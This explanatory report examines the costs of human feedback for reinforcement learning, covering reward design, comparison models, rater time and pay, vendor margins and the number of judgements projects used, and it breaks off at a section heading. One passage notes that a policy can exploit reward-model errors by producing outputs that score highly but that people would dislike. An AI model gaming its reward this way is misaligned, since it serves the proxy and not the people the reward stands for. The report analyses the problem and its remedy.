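# The cost and practicality of human feedback in specifying rewards for reinforcement learning

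## How people supply a reward, and which costs to count

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, gets a number for what it did, and changes so that later attempts earn higher numbers. The rule that assigns those numbers is called a reward function. The trained system, seen as a rule for choosing actions or words, is called a policy. For a board game, the designer can write the reward function in one line: a point for a win, nothing for a loss. Many useful tasks can't be scored so simply, but people can supply the reward by judging what the system does. Collecting their judgements takes time and money, so a designer who plans to do it needs to know which expenses to count and what benefits to weigh against them.

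*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought human comparisons to large-scale reinforcement learning, gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Anyone who looks at the plate can tell whether the egg came out well, but a designer has to write the reward in terms of what the robot's sensors measure, such as joint angles, temperatures and camera pixels. Fixing one flaw in that reward can introduce another. Points for stirring could produce a robot that keeps stirring after the egg has burned, and a penalty for heat, added to prevent burning, could produce one that never lights the stove.

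Specialists also have trouble designing rewards. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of the reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners polled said they design rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said their final rewards are sub-optimal.

### The reward design problem

Two different numbers are in play here. One is the reward that drives training. The other is the designer's own verdict on the finished policy, which the literature calls fitness. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the two and turned the choice of a reward into a search problem. In the notation that later work uses:

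R* = argmax E[F(A(R))]

The innermost term of the formula, R, is one of a set of candidate reward functions. A is the learning procedure, which uses R to train a policy in a given environment. F is the fitness function, which scores how well that policy does what the designer wants. E averages the score over the randomness in training and testing. The argmax picks the candidate with the highest average, called R*. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives the example of a robot hand. Its reward might combine the gripper's distance from an object, its contact with the object and the object's height, but the designer only cares how reliably the trained hand picks things up.

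Singh and colleagues built a small simulated world in which using the fitness function F as the reward fails. A creature lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every time step in which it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty creature cannot eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and the best one penalized the creature 0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but only 0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty. This small extra penalty for thirst is not part of the fitness function, yet every reward function that beat the best one based only on hunger included such a penalty. When a reward function made quenched thirst too attractive, the creature kept its thirst quenched but ate less.

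So a designer who can write F down may still have to search for R. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) claims that anyone able to write a good fitness measure could write the reward about as easily. The grid world is a counterexample to that as a general rule, since its fitness function was trivial but finding its best reward took an exhaustive search. The claim is much more convincing for the tasks the paper addresses, such as driving a car well, where people recognise quality but struggle to put it into numbers. In those tasks F exists only in people's heads, and the only way to evaluate it is to ask them. Designers do this in two main ways, which differ in what the person looks at.

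### Comparing outputs

The first route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person could in principle score everything the system does, but reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so Christiano and colleagues judged direct human scoring prohibitively expensive. Instead, they had people judge less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment and trained a network to predict their judgments of the rest.

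The process runs in a loop:

1. The current policy produces outputs. These may be short video clips of a simulated robot or, for a language model, two answers to the same question.
2. A rater, meaning a person who gives judgements, sees two outputs and picks the better one. One such judgement is a comparison, or label. Raters in the 2017 experiments could also call a tie, or say that they could not compare the clips, in which case the researchers dropped the pair.
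3. The developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each output a score, so that its scores agree with the raters' choices as well as possible.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to raise the reward model's score.
5. The improved policy produces new outputs, and some of them go back to the raters.

A round is one pass of collecting feedback and retraining. Christiano and colleagues ran all the steps at once, continuously passing clips and answers between them, but teams that buy comparisons for language models usually get them in batches.

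Step 3 needs a rule that connects scores to choices, because a rater supplies a choice and the policy trains on a score. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 in 100 raters would choose A. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Fitting adjusts the network to make the sum of these penalties small.

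The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, so a designer cannot tell from a score of 12 alone whether the behavior is good. The formula also assumes that raters hardly ever err when the gap is wide, which is untrue of people who click through hundreds of clips. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 73% to about 71% and caps predictions at 95%, however large the gap.

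RLHF addresses the reward design problem only indirectly. Fitting finds the reward that best predicts raters' choices among the outputs they saw, whereas R* is the reward whose trained policy turns out best. The two can differ when training leads the policy to produce outputs unlike any that raters have judged, because the reward model may give high scores to outputs people would dislike. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training kept the policy from exploiting such errors. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, similarly writes that comparisons for language models work best as on-policy data, meaning that raters judge outputs of the current model or a close relative. Old comparisons therefore lose some of their value as the policy changes, and a budget for RLHF usually has to cover several rounds of collection.

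### Judging trained policies

The second route keeps the reward as ordinary code and searches over versions of it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which puts 14 published methods into one framework, splits this search into five stages. First, a language model writes several candidate reward functions from a description of the task. Some methods then screen the candidates for coding errors or other signs of trouble. Next, the system trains a policy on each remaining candidate. An evaluator, which may be a benchmark, a model or a person, assesses the policies. Finally, the method selects one or more of the best candidates, and the language model revises their code for the next round.

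When people take part in this loop, they judge how fully trained policies behave. In *REvolve*, evaluators watched pairs of 30- to 40-second videos of policies driving. They chose the better video in each pair and ticked boxes for the aspects of the driving that satisfied them or needed improvement. *REvolve* converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players and are closely related to Bradley-Terry scores. The language model GPT-4 then received the ticked responses and either altered one component of a reward function or combined components from two reward functions.

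This route fits the formula for R* more closely, because people judge the trained policy A(R) itself and so stand in for F. It also gives the designer a reward that a person can read and edit, which Hazra and colleagues stress for safety-critical work such as driving. A reward model, by contrast, is a network whose outputs are hard to explain. The drawback is that each new candidate in a reward search needs its own training run before people can judge it, whereas RLHF can supply a new pair of clips with almost no extra work because the policy is already producing behaviour.

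Human effort can also grow quickly. *Eureka*, which relied on a computed fitness score, searched for five rounds with 16 candidates in each. If people had instead compared every pair of policies within each round, they would have faced 120 pairs a round and 600 in all. Watching clips as long as those in *REvolve*, one after the other, would have taken them between 10 and 13 hours for one search. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* that having people compare every pair largely defeats the purpose of an automated search. In their system for a racing game, a model that can interpret video compares all the pairs, and a person comments only on the winner of each round, so human work grows with the number of rounds but not with the number of candidates.

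### What goes into the bill

The same items turn up on both routes, in different proportions:

Cost = (judgements × minutes each × pay per minute) + checking + vendor margin + (computing per round × rounds) + staff time

The cost people usually quote is the raters' pay. Christiano and colleagues collected 700 comparisons for each of eight simulated robotics tasks, at three to five seconds per comparison, or between 35 minutes and an hour of rater time per task. A cost estimate has to count every judgement the buyer pays for, which can be well above the number used in training. Lambert expects teams to discard a larger share of the early batches in a contract, while buyer and vendor are still agreeing on what a good judgement looks like. If a third of the comparisons are discarded, each usable one costs 50% more.

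Checking covers getting second opinions on the same pair, asking test questions with known answers, and removing careless work. Vendor margin is what a data company charges on top of raters' pay for recruiting and managing them. A team that hires its own raters spends staff time on this work instead. Staff time also includes preparing for the data to arrive. According to Lambert, the team and the vendor agree on long instruction documents full of corner cases, and the training and evaluation software has to be ready before the first delivery because comparisons go stale if the team can't use them promptly.

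Computing costs vary the most between projects. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) reports fine-tuning a language model with eight billion parameters on 10,000 examples in about an hour on one rented processor. At the rental price it gives and the annotation price it quotes from earlier work, a human-annotated example costs about 3,000 to 6,000 times as much to obtain as to train on. In the racing project, by contrast, one author supplied all the human feedback, while a single full-length training run takes about ten days on a graphics processor and a dozen game consoles. Halving the raters' bill would save a great deal in the first setting and almost nothing in the second.

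Published totals rarely include every cost. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), which evaluates human comparisons against machine-made ones, counts only annotators' labour on the human side, to match what it measures on the machine side. That is fair for the paper's purpose, but a project budget that used the same figure would leave out checking, margin, computing and staff.

Calendar time should be counted separately from money, because a project can afford every judgement it needs and still finish too late to be useful. Twice as many raters can finish in half the weeks for about the same total pay. Successive rounds of feedback are harder to speed up this way, because raters cannot judge the next policy until it exists. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a set of reward models, reports that a single comparison took between ten seconds and five minutes, while the whole annotation effort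 took fewer than 20 annotators roughly nine months.

### Worth it compared with what

A policy that improves after human feedback has not yet shown that the feedback was worth buying. The designer could have done something cheaper with the same weeks: written a reward by hand, let a language model search for one against a computed score, borrowed an existing reward model, or used AI feedback, which means judgements from a model in place of human ones. Lambert observes that many teams new to RLHF skip human data altogether and take one of the last two options. The sensible test is therefore whether

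value with human feedback − value of the best cheaper alternative > the difference in their costs

Suppose that a language model trained on human comparisons beats its predecessor in 65% of trials, and that a version trained on AI feedback beats the same predecessor in 62%. A win rate of 50% would mean no change, so human feedback seems to have added 15 points over the predecessor. But it added three points over AI feedback, and the extra money has to be worth spending for those three points. *Human or Synthetic?* instead fixes the budget and tests which kind of data yields the better model, so that the cheaper source gets credit for the larger quantity it can supply.

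Value comes in two forms, a policy that does the task better and insight, meaning knowledge that the designer can use again. Ma and colleagues note in the Gran Turismo work that a user's stated goal is often imperfect, and that users refine their idea of a good driver only by watching agents drive. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) extracts insight from existing judgements by turning a set of comparisons into written principles that a person can read and check for bias. Reuse of the reward model is a separate benefit, because a team can carry a model over to its next task without having understood anything new. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, counts this reuse among the advantages of training a reward model.

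A reward model needs enough comparisons to predict raters' choices across everything the policy might do, but an insight from human feedback may need only one attentive viewer. During the experiments for *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a model had been scoring clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome it was supposed to assess. People who looked at the clips noticed the problem, and the researchers rendered the clips again. A thousand more comparisons of the same clips would have cost far more and would not have fixed the camera angle.

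## What one human judgement costs

The labour cost of a judgement depends first on what the rater has to do. Raters can approve or reject one output, compare two, score one on a scale, rank several, or write down what is wrong. The more demanding forms of feedback take longer but give the designer more to train on, so it makes sense to compare them by how much training information they yield per paid minute.

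### Time and information in each form of feedback

In information theory, one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. A judgement with N possible answers gives at most log2(N) bits, so a binary rating (thumbs up or thumbs down) and a comparison of two outputs each give at most one bit. A five-point rating gives at most 2.3 bits, and a full ranking of four outputs, which has 24 possible orders, gives at most 4.6.

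Real answers carry less information than these maximums. If a reward model accurately gives output A a 95% chance of winning a comparison, the rater's choice provides at most 0.29 bits on average. Scales lose some of their advantage because one rater's 4 may be another's 3, so part of the extra detail describes the rater rather than the output. Comparisons avoid this problem because the rater only chooses between two outputs, but looking at both roughly doubles the time when outputs are long.

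Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, measured how time and information trade off in a very small task, judging whether a word has a positive or negative connotation. They recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and asked two kinds of question. In a selection question, the participant picked the most positive word in a list and said whether that word was positive or negative. In a ranking question, the participant put the whole list in order and marked where the positive words ended. After dropping people who failed attention checks, the researchers had selection times from 83 participants and ranking times from 63. They fitted a straight line to each, where n is the number of words shown:

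selection time = 4.01 + 0.63n seconds

ranking time = −0.32 + 4.41n seconds

An extra word adds only 0.63 seconds to a selection, because a participant can skim it. In a ranking it adds 4.41 seconds, about the same as the 4.37 seconds reported for a binary rating of a single word. A straight line fitted the ranking times better than the quadratic curve one might expect if participants compared every pair of words.

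The researchers trained a program to classify words and counted how many answers of each form it needed to reach 75% accuracy. The answers came from simulated raters, programs that drew their answers from published human scores. Multiplying the counts by the measured times gives the total rater time in the last column.

| Form of question | Time per answer | Most information per answer | Answers needed | Total rater time |
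|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary rating of one word | 4.4 seconds | 1 bit | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Select one of four words and rate it | 6.5 seconds | 3 bits | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark the dividing line | 17.3 seconds | 6.9 bits | 191 | 55 minutes |

(The paper prints 4.3 bits for ranking, but its own formula gives 6.9: there are 24 possible orders and five places for the dividing line, which makes 120 possible answers.)

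Ranking cut the number of answers by 85% but rater time by only 42%. Selection needed more than twice as many answers as ranking but took slightly less time. If raters are paid by the hour, ranking therefore costs slightly more than selection, even though it needs fewer answers.

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore propose choosing the question with the highest information rate:

information rate = expected information from the answer / expected time to answer

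The researchers estimated that selection questions worked best with three words, because longer lists added time faster than information. Ranking questions kept improving up to ten words, the longest list they considered, which took about 44 seconds to answer. Choosing questions this way cut learning time by more than 57% compared with binary ratings alone. The result depends heavily on response times. When the researchers assumed different ones, the best question became a choice between two words. A designer would do better to time a few dozen people on the real task than to borrow these figures.

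The cost of a human judgement depends mainly on reading time. A rater can read a single word at a glance, but a chatbot's answer may take a minute. Comparing four such answers as six separate pairs would take 12 minutes of reading. One rater who reads all four and ranks them covers the same six pairs in four minutes, plus the time to sort them. The ranking gives less information than six independent comparisons, though, because it carries at most 4.6 bits rather than six, and a rater who misjudges one answer can get three pairs wrong at once.

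### Comparing groups

A rater can also compare whole groups of outputs. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues built an interface that sorts clips of a simulated robot into a tree of similar movements. The rater picks two branches and says which group of clips is better. Each choice produces several pairwise preferences.

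Ten experts, each with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning, taught a one-legged robot to move to the right using both this interface and an ordinary one that showed two clips at a time. Each expert spent 21 minutes judging clips on each interface, in seven three-minute rounds, and the system retrained the robot after every round. Some experts started with the grouped interface and others with the ordinary one, so that practice would not favour either.

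The experts gave 86.7% more preferences with groups than with pairs in the same time. Measured against the task's true reward, 10.8% of the grouped preferences were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs. Grouped comparison gave the better policy in seven of the ten sessions, and the average reward was 1,043, against 648 for pairs. This evidence is promising but weak. If the two interfaces were equally good, the grouped one would win seven or more sessions about 17% of the time, and the researchers do not claim statistical significance.

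The experts also found the grouped interface harder to use. The one who trained the best policy overall, using that interface, described ordinary pairs as "less cognitively demanding". A gain that holds for 21 minutes may shrink over a working day, as tired raters begin to sort less finely. The researchers advise using fewer than 200 clips per round, and they doubt that the design would scale to the much larger range of outputs of a language model.

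In simulations by Kompatscher and colleagues, a rater produced 1,209 preferences on average when an algorithm chose the groups, compared with 400 from pairs. But with the same number of preferences, the algorithm's groups trained worse policies than pairs did. Each preference was therefore less useful, so a buyer should be careful about judging feedback by the number of preferences. The best results came from a simulated rater who chose groups covering the whole range from bad behaviour to good, but that rater could see the true rewards, which no real person can.

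### Who decides when to ask

Effort matters most when people give feedback while doing another job. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 studies, selected from 199 records, of robots that learn from the people who work beside them. The studies used ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations, collected through screens, speech, cameras and brain signals. The review found no format that suited every application. Eight of the studies counted the feedback they collected, five measured the mental load on the people who gave it, and two checked whether it was correct.

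The same researchers then ran an experiment in virtual reality. Participants sorted crates by colour while a robot carried the crates back and forth, and they gave a thumbs up or down on whether the robot was keeping enough distance. Twenty-one of them saw a prompt after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. The other 23 opened the rating panel whenever they wanted. In sessions of up to 15 minutes, prompted participants gave an average of 9.2 ratings and the others gave 5.2. The researchers found no credible difference between the groups in mental load or in the time spent on each rating.

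Prompts produced more answers but probably not more information. Of the prompted answers, 93% were positive, against 78% of the volunteered ones, and the volunteered answers matched much more closely how safe participants later said they had felt. An answer that is positive 93% of the time carries at most 0.37 bits, and one that is positive 78% of the time carries at most 0.76. Multiplied by the number of answers, that gives a maximum of about 3.4 bits for a prompted session and 4.0 for an unprompted one.

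Coroiu and colleagues caution that the prompts may have encouraged positive answers because they arrived just as the robot finished a delivery. Prompts at a more awkward moment might have drawn more complaints. Waiting for people to volunteer feedback risks getting none, and the researchers had to exclude four further participants who finished the session without giving any.

### Written criticism

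Written criticism has no fixed limit on what it can convey, because it can describe faults that nobody thought to put on a rating scale. It is also the slowest form of feedback. *You Could Be Next*, a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine that appears in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows people who do this kind of work for Mercor, a company that hires professionals to train AI models. In one project, they wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made that answer ideal. Each of these tasks took several hours. A short comment on a chatbot's answer takes perhaps two or three minutes on top of the reading.

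The extra information also takes more work to use. A reward model trained on comparisons cannot use a paragraph of criticism directly, so a person or a language model first has to turn the criticism into a choice, a grade or a change to the reward code. The tick boxes in *REvolve* are a quick compromise, since they record a reason without anyone having to write. Full written comments make most sense when there are few outputs to judge and each takes substantial resources to produce, as with the winning driver of each round in the Gran Turismo project.

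### What raters earn

Raters' hourly pay varies even more than the time they take per judgement. *Mercor*, an investment blog post by selinasstack, puts pay for general raters (people hired without a specialist qualification) at about $20 an hour in the United States at Scale AI, one of the older data companies. Some of the company's experts get up to $150.

Job listings show a much wider range. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks the public job boards of companies that hire raters and other AI trainers, and it counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on December 4, 2026. For each company it takes the median advertised rate in a field. The lowest and highest of these medians were:

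| Field | Lowest company median | Highest company median |
|---|---|---|
| English-language work | $12 | $160 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 |
| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 |
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 |

Advertised pay varies partly because companies hire in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying company typically advertises 4.35 times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. Part of that gap probably reflects harder tasks and stricter entry requirements, but it still makes it hard to predict what a buyer will pay from the job title alone.

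The highest rates go to narrow specialists. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (October 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported advertised rates of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. The headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives a higher figure. A planner can use these rates as an upper bound, but they are a poor guide to ordinary earnings, which also depend on how many hours of work are available.

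*When you go from $2 million a month* (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026), a post on Mercor's engineering blog, reports that more than $14 million a week is paid through the platform to more than 30,000 active contractors. That averages roughly $470 each per week, or less than 12 hours of work at $40 an hour. Earnings vary widely, though. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

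This market for professionals is recent. According to gadallon, in *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*, early data companies such as Scale AI relied on crowdsourced workers in developing countries for very small, simple labelling tasks. Language models can now do much of that work faster and more cheaply. selinasstack gives the example of Appen, a data company whose market value fell from about $4.5 billion at its 2020 peak to about $140 million, and which lost Google, its largest customer, in early 2024. On Prolific, by contrast, experts now make up 30% of participants, according to PYMNTS. Low-paid work still exists, as the $12 listings show, but a 2026 budget based on wages from earlier years will usually be too low.

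### What the buyer pays above wages

Raters need instructions and practice before their answers are useful. In the study of grouped comparison, each expert spent 30 minutes learning the two interfaces and 42 minutes judging clips, out of a visit of about two hours. Each expert received a €30 voucher, which works out at about €15 per hour of attendance but about €43 per hour of judging. Long projects spread this overhead over more judgements, while projects that often change their instructions or raters incur it repeatedly.

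Checking the answers adds to the cost. In the word study, a fifth of the questions had known answers and served only to catch careless participants, so the researchers collected 25 answers for every 20 they could use, even before excluding participants who failed. Buyers who want to know how often raters agree also pay a second person to repeat part of the work, and each repeat costs as much as the original. The amount of disagreement, and the number of extra judgements it calls for, depend on the task. Whether the buyer pays for rejected work depends on the contract.

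The largest addition is usually the vendor's margin, and Mercor's financial documents give a rare indication of its size. Based on those documents, The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (July 2026) reported revenue of $614 million for the first half of the year, about 91% of it from companies that build large general-purpose AI models. A Chinese-language summary of the report, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), adds that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, leaving about a third for the company.

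Other figures support that share. Sacra, an investment research company, puts contractor payments at 60% to 70% of gross revenue. Mercor says it pays out more than $2 million a day. At $2 million a day, payments over 181 days would come to $362 million, or 59% of the half-year's revenue. This comparison is rough because payments were growing quickly during those months. The share applies to the full price customers pay, since SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Mercor's revenue figures include everything customers pay for training data and that the company charges a flat percentage fee.

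If two thirds of the price reaches the rater, the buyer pays $1.50 for every dollar of wages. That figure may well rise. 茄子 puts Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, at 27% last year and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and reports a company forecast of 46% for next year. If contractor pay makes up nearly all the direct costs, the buyer paid about $1.37 per dollar of wages at the 27% margin and would pay about $1.85 at 46%.

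### Costs that fall on raters

Raters bear some costs of human feedback that don't appear on the buyer's invoice. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs seeking extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees facing a hard job market. Most are contractors, so a vendor can hire hundreds for a project and drop them when it ends.

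In *You Could Be Next*, managers paused one worker's well-paid project two days after she joined, then cancelled it a few days later. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. On her next project, managers would announce new tasks half an hour ahead, and everyone would stop other work and race to finish as many as possible before they ran out. A later job paid $8 an hour less and allowed the same time for harder tasks. Another worker heard for five weeks that a project was about to start. The feature drew on more than 30 workers, and almost everyone interviewed said that projects tended to demand more over time, in fewer hours and for less pay.

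Monitoring adds to the pressure. Mercor's contractors install software that records their working time to the second, and the company may deduct time the software classes as unproductive. According to 凤凰网's version of the feature, one man switched the timer off while he read instructions to look faster. When he ran over the allotted time, he switched it off again and finished the task unpaid. The companies say they need the software to record hours accurately and to stop workers from using AI.

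If raters work off the clock, the recorded minutes per judgement are too low, and a planner who relies on them will underestimate the time the next project needs. Time pressure can also damage the data. One retail specialist had to write tasks that a model would fail, and managers cut the time allowed for each from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked chatbots to help her write the tasks. Her client was paying for human expertise, and the time records didn't show that chatbots had helped. These accounts come from workers who agreed to talk to a reporter, so they may not be typical, but they give a buyer good reason to ask a vendor how it sets time limits and whether it pays for time spent reading instructions.

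### A worked labour budget

A planner can combine these items in one formula:

price per usable comparison = (minutes / 60) × hourly wage × (1 + share repeated) / share of the price that reaches raters

A hypothetical order for 20,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, at three minutes each, would take 1,000 hours. Three minutes is an assumption, within the range of ten seconds to five minutes reported for *Skywork-Reward-V2*. At $40 an hour, wages come to $40,000. If a second rater repeats 20% of the comparisons, the total rises to 24,000 judgements, 1,200 hours and $48,000 in wages. If 67% of the price reaches the raters, the buyer pays $48,000 / 0.67, or about $71,600. That is $3.58 per comparison, compared with $2.00 in wages for a single judgement.

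The same order at other wages, with everything else unchanged, would cost:

| Rater and hourly wage | Wages | Price to the buyer | Price per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rater, $20 | $24,000 | $36,000 | $1.79 |
| Starting example, $40 | $48,000 | $72,000 | $3.58 |
| Software engineer, $120 | $144,000 | $215,000 | $10.75 |
| Civil rights attorney, $400 | $480,000 | $716,000 | $35.82 |

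At the attorney's rate, the order costs ten times as much as in the starting example, but few projects need an attorney for every comparison. If only 10% of the questions depend on a point of law, the buyer can send those to attorneys and the rest to raters at $40. The total is then about $136,000, more than half of which pays for the attorneys. Someone has to sort the questions first, and any legal questions they miss would go to general raters, who would have to guess.

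The time per comparison matters as much as the wage. The $40 order would cost $119,000 at five minutes per comparison and $24,000 at one minute. It would cost about $2,000 at five seconds, the slower end of the range for the robot clips that Christiano and colleagues used. A short pilot to measure the time per comparison can therefore prevent a larger budgeting error than negotiating the vendor's fee can.

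An hour of training for each of 50 raters, at $40 an hour and with the same margin, would add $3,000 to the buyer's bill. Training 50 attorneys would add $30,000. If the buyer has to pay for rejected judgements and rejects one in ten, the original $72,000 becomes about $80,000, before any training. If the vendor's margin rose to the 46% that Mercor forecasts, the original order would cost about $89,000.

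All of these totals assume that the invoiced hours match the hours worked. Suppose the vendor allows three minutes for a comparison that takes four, and raters finish the last minute off the clock. The buyer still pays $72,000, but across 24,000 judgements the raters work 400 unpaid hours, worth $16,000 at the agreed rate, and their effective wage falls from $40 an hour to $30.

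## How many judgements a task needs

The number of comparisons affects the total cost as much as the price of each one, and it varies enormously between published projects. The smallest project below used 700 comparisons to train a simulated robot, and the largest used 1.4 million to train a chatbot. No formula gives the right number for a new task, but researchers can explain most of the variation between these projects, and a pilot can replace much of the remaining guesswork.

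### Reported counts

The early projects trained simulated robots and video-game players. Besides the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues trained policies for seven Atari games and for a few behaviours that had no existing reward, such as a backflip. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) used Atari games again, with a different learning algorithm.

Human feedback was next used to train language models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes a model trained to summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's first widely known model trained this way. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes an early Anthropic chatbot,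 and *Llama 2* (2023) describes Meta's.

The largest recent disclosure is NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which released a dataset that anyone may use to train a reward model. Two later papers give a sense of how much feedback is now ordinary, although people did not supply the answers during training in either one. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated rater built from a large Google model, and *AERO* (2026) used an oracle, a source of answers that the experiment treats as correct.

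| Year | Source | What the judgements covered | Reported count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robots | 700 comparisons per task |
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | New behaviours, such as a backflip | 800 to 1,300 per behaviour |
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | Atari games | 5,500 per game |
| 2018 | *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* | Atari games | 3,400 or 6,800 per game |
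| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | 64,832 comparisons |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Answers to instructions | Rankings for 33,000 prompts |
| 2022 | Bai and colleagues | Chatbot replies | 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness, 44,000 for harm |
| 2023 | *Llama 2* | Chatbot replies | 1,418,091 comparisons |
| 2025 | Wang, Zeng and colleagues | Chat, science, code and 13 languages | 40,476 pairs, three to five raters each |
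| 2026 | Asghari and colleagues | Answers to varied prompts | 200,000 simulated choices |
| 2026 | *AERO* | Ordinary online training, as a baseline | 192,000 oracle queries |

The units in the last column differ, which can change a budget severalfold. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Four answers contain six pairs and nine contain 36, so 33,000 rankings amount to between 198,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. NVIDIA's 40,476 pairs took at least 121,000 separate judgements, not counting those for the pairs it threw away. Anthropic collected about four comparisons per conversation, so its 162,000 comparisons came from about 40,000 conversations.

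The biggest count in the table is three years old, and the companies that train today's strongest models have disclosed very little since. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. As of 2026, no open model has been released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and nobody outside the companies knows what share of the latest models' feedback comes from people rather than other models. The companies still buy human judgements. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all hiring specialists for this work in 2025.

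Contract sizes give a rough idea of the scale. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one. That would buy about 140,000 comparisons at $3.58 each, the price in the earlier example with $40-an-hour raters, or 14,000 at the attorneys' rate.

### What the reward depends on

A reward that depends on only a few quantities takes fewer comparisons to learn. The true rewards in the robot tasks were simple formulas of distances, positions and velocities. In the Atari games, the reward model took images of the screen as input and needed several times as many comparisons.

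Theory can make this more precise when the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of features. For a driving policy, the designer might want to learn the weights on speed, distance from the kerb and sharpness of braking. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) analyses a method that keeps track of every set of weights still consistent with the raters' answers. When the policy produces a new output, the method checks whether all these sets give roughly the same difference in reward between that output and a fixed reference output. If they do, training uses that difference as the score, without asking the raters. Otherwise, raters compare the two outputs many times. The method estimates the difference from the share of comparisons the new output wins, then discards any weights that don't fit the estimate.

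Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of questions grows no faster than

d² / (α² × e²)

Here d is the number of features and e is the error in the reward that the learning algorithm can tolerate. Doubling d or halving e can quadruple the number of questions. The square of d arises because roughly d different outputs cause disagreement among the remaining weights, and the repeats needed for each output also grow with d.

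The remaining term, α, measures how strongly raters' choices respond to a difference in reward. The bound fails if raters never make mistakes, because a rater who always picks the better output, however small the gap, shows which output is better but not by how much. Suppose one policy always drives adequately, while another drives superbly half the time and badly the other half. To choose between them, we need to know whether superb is further above adequate than bad is below it. Error-free choices between single drives can't show this, and Wang, Liu and Jin prove that the best policy may then be impossible to identify.

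A planner can't readily apply this bound to a large network. It assumes that the true reward is one of the candidates and that the designer knows exactly how raters' errors depend on the gap between outputs. It also requires a value for d. Setting d to the number of parameters in InstructGPT's reward model, six billion, and squaring it gives a 20-digit number. Even counting only the few thousand inputs to such a network's last layer gives more than ten million. Yet 33,000 rankings were enough to train a useful reward model.

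Pretraining probably explains most of that gap. The reward model starts as a language model that can already tell a polite answer from a rude one, so it mainly has to learn from the comparisons how much each quality matters. *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2024) proves a guarantee for deep networks that depends on hidden low-dimensional structure in the task instead of the number of inputs. But nobody knows how to measure that hidden dimension for a chatbot before collecting data. The linear bound is therefore useful for estimating how the number of comparisons scales, for example when a designer wants half the error, but not for setting the number itself.

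### Close options and rater noise

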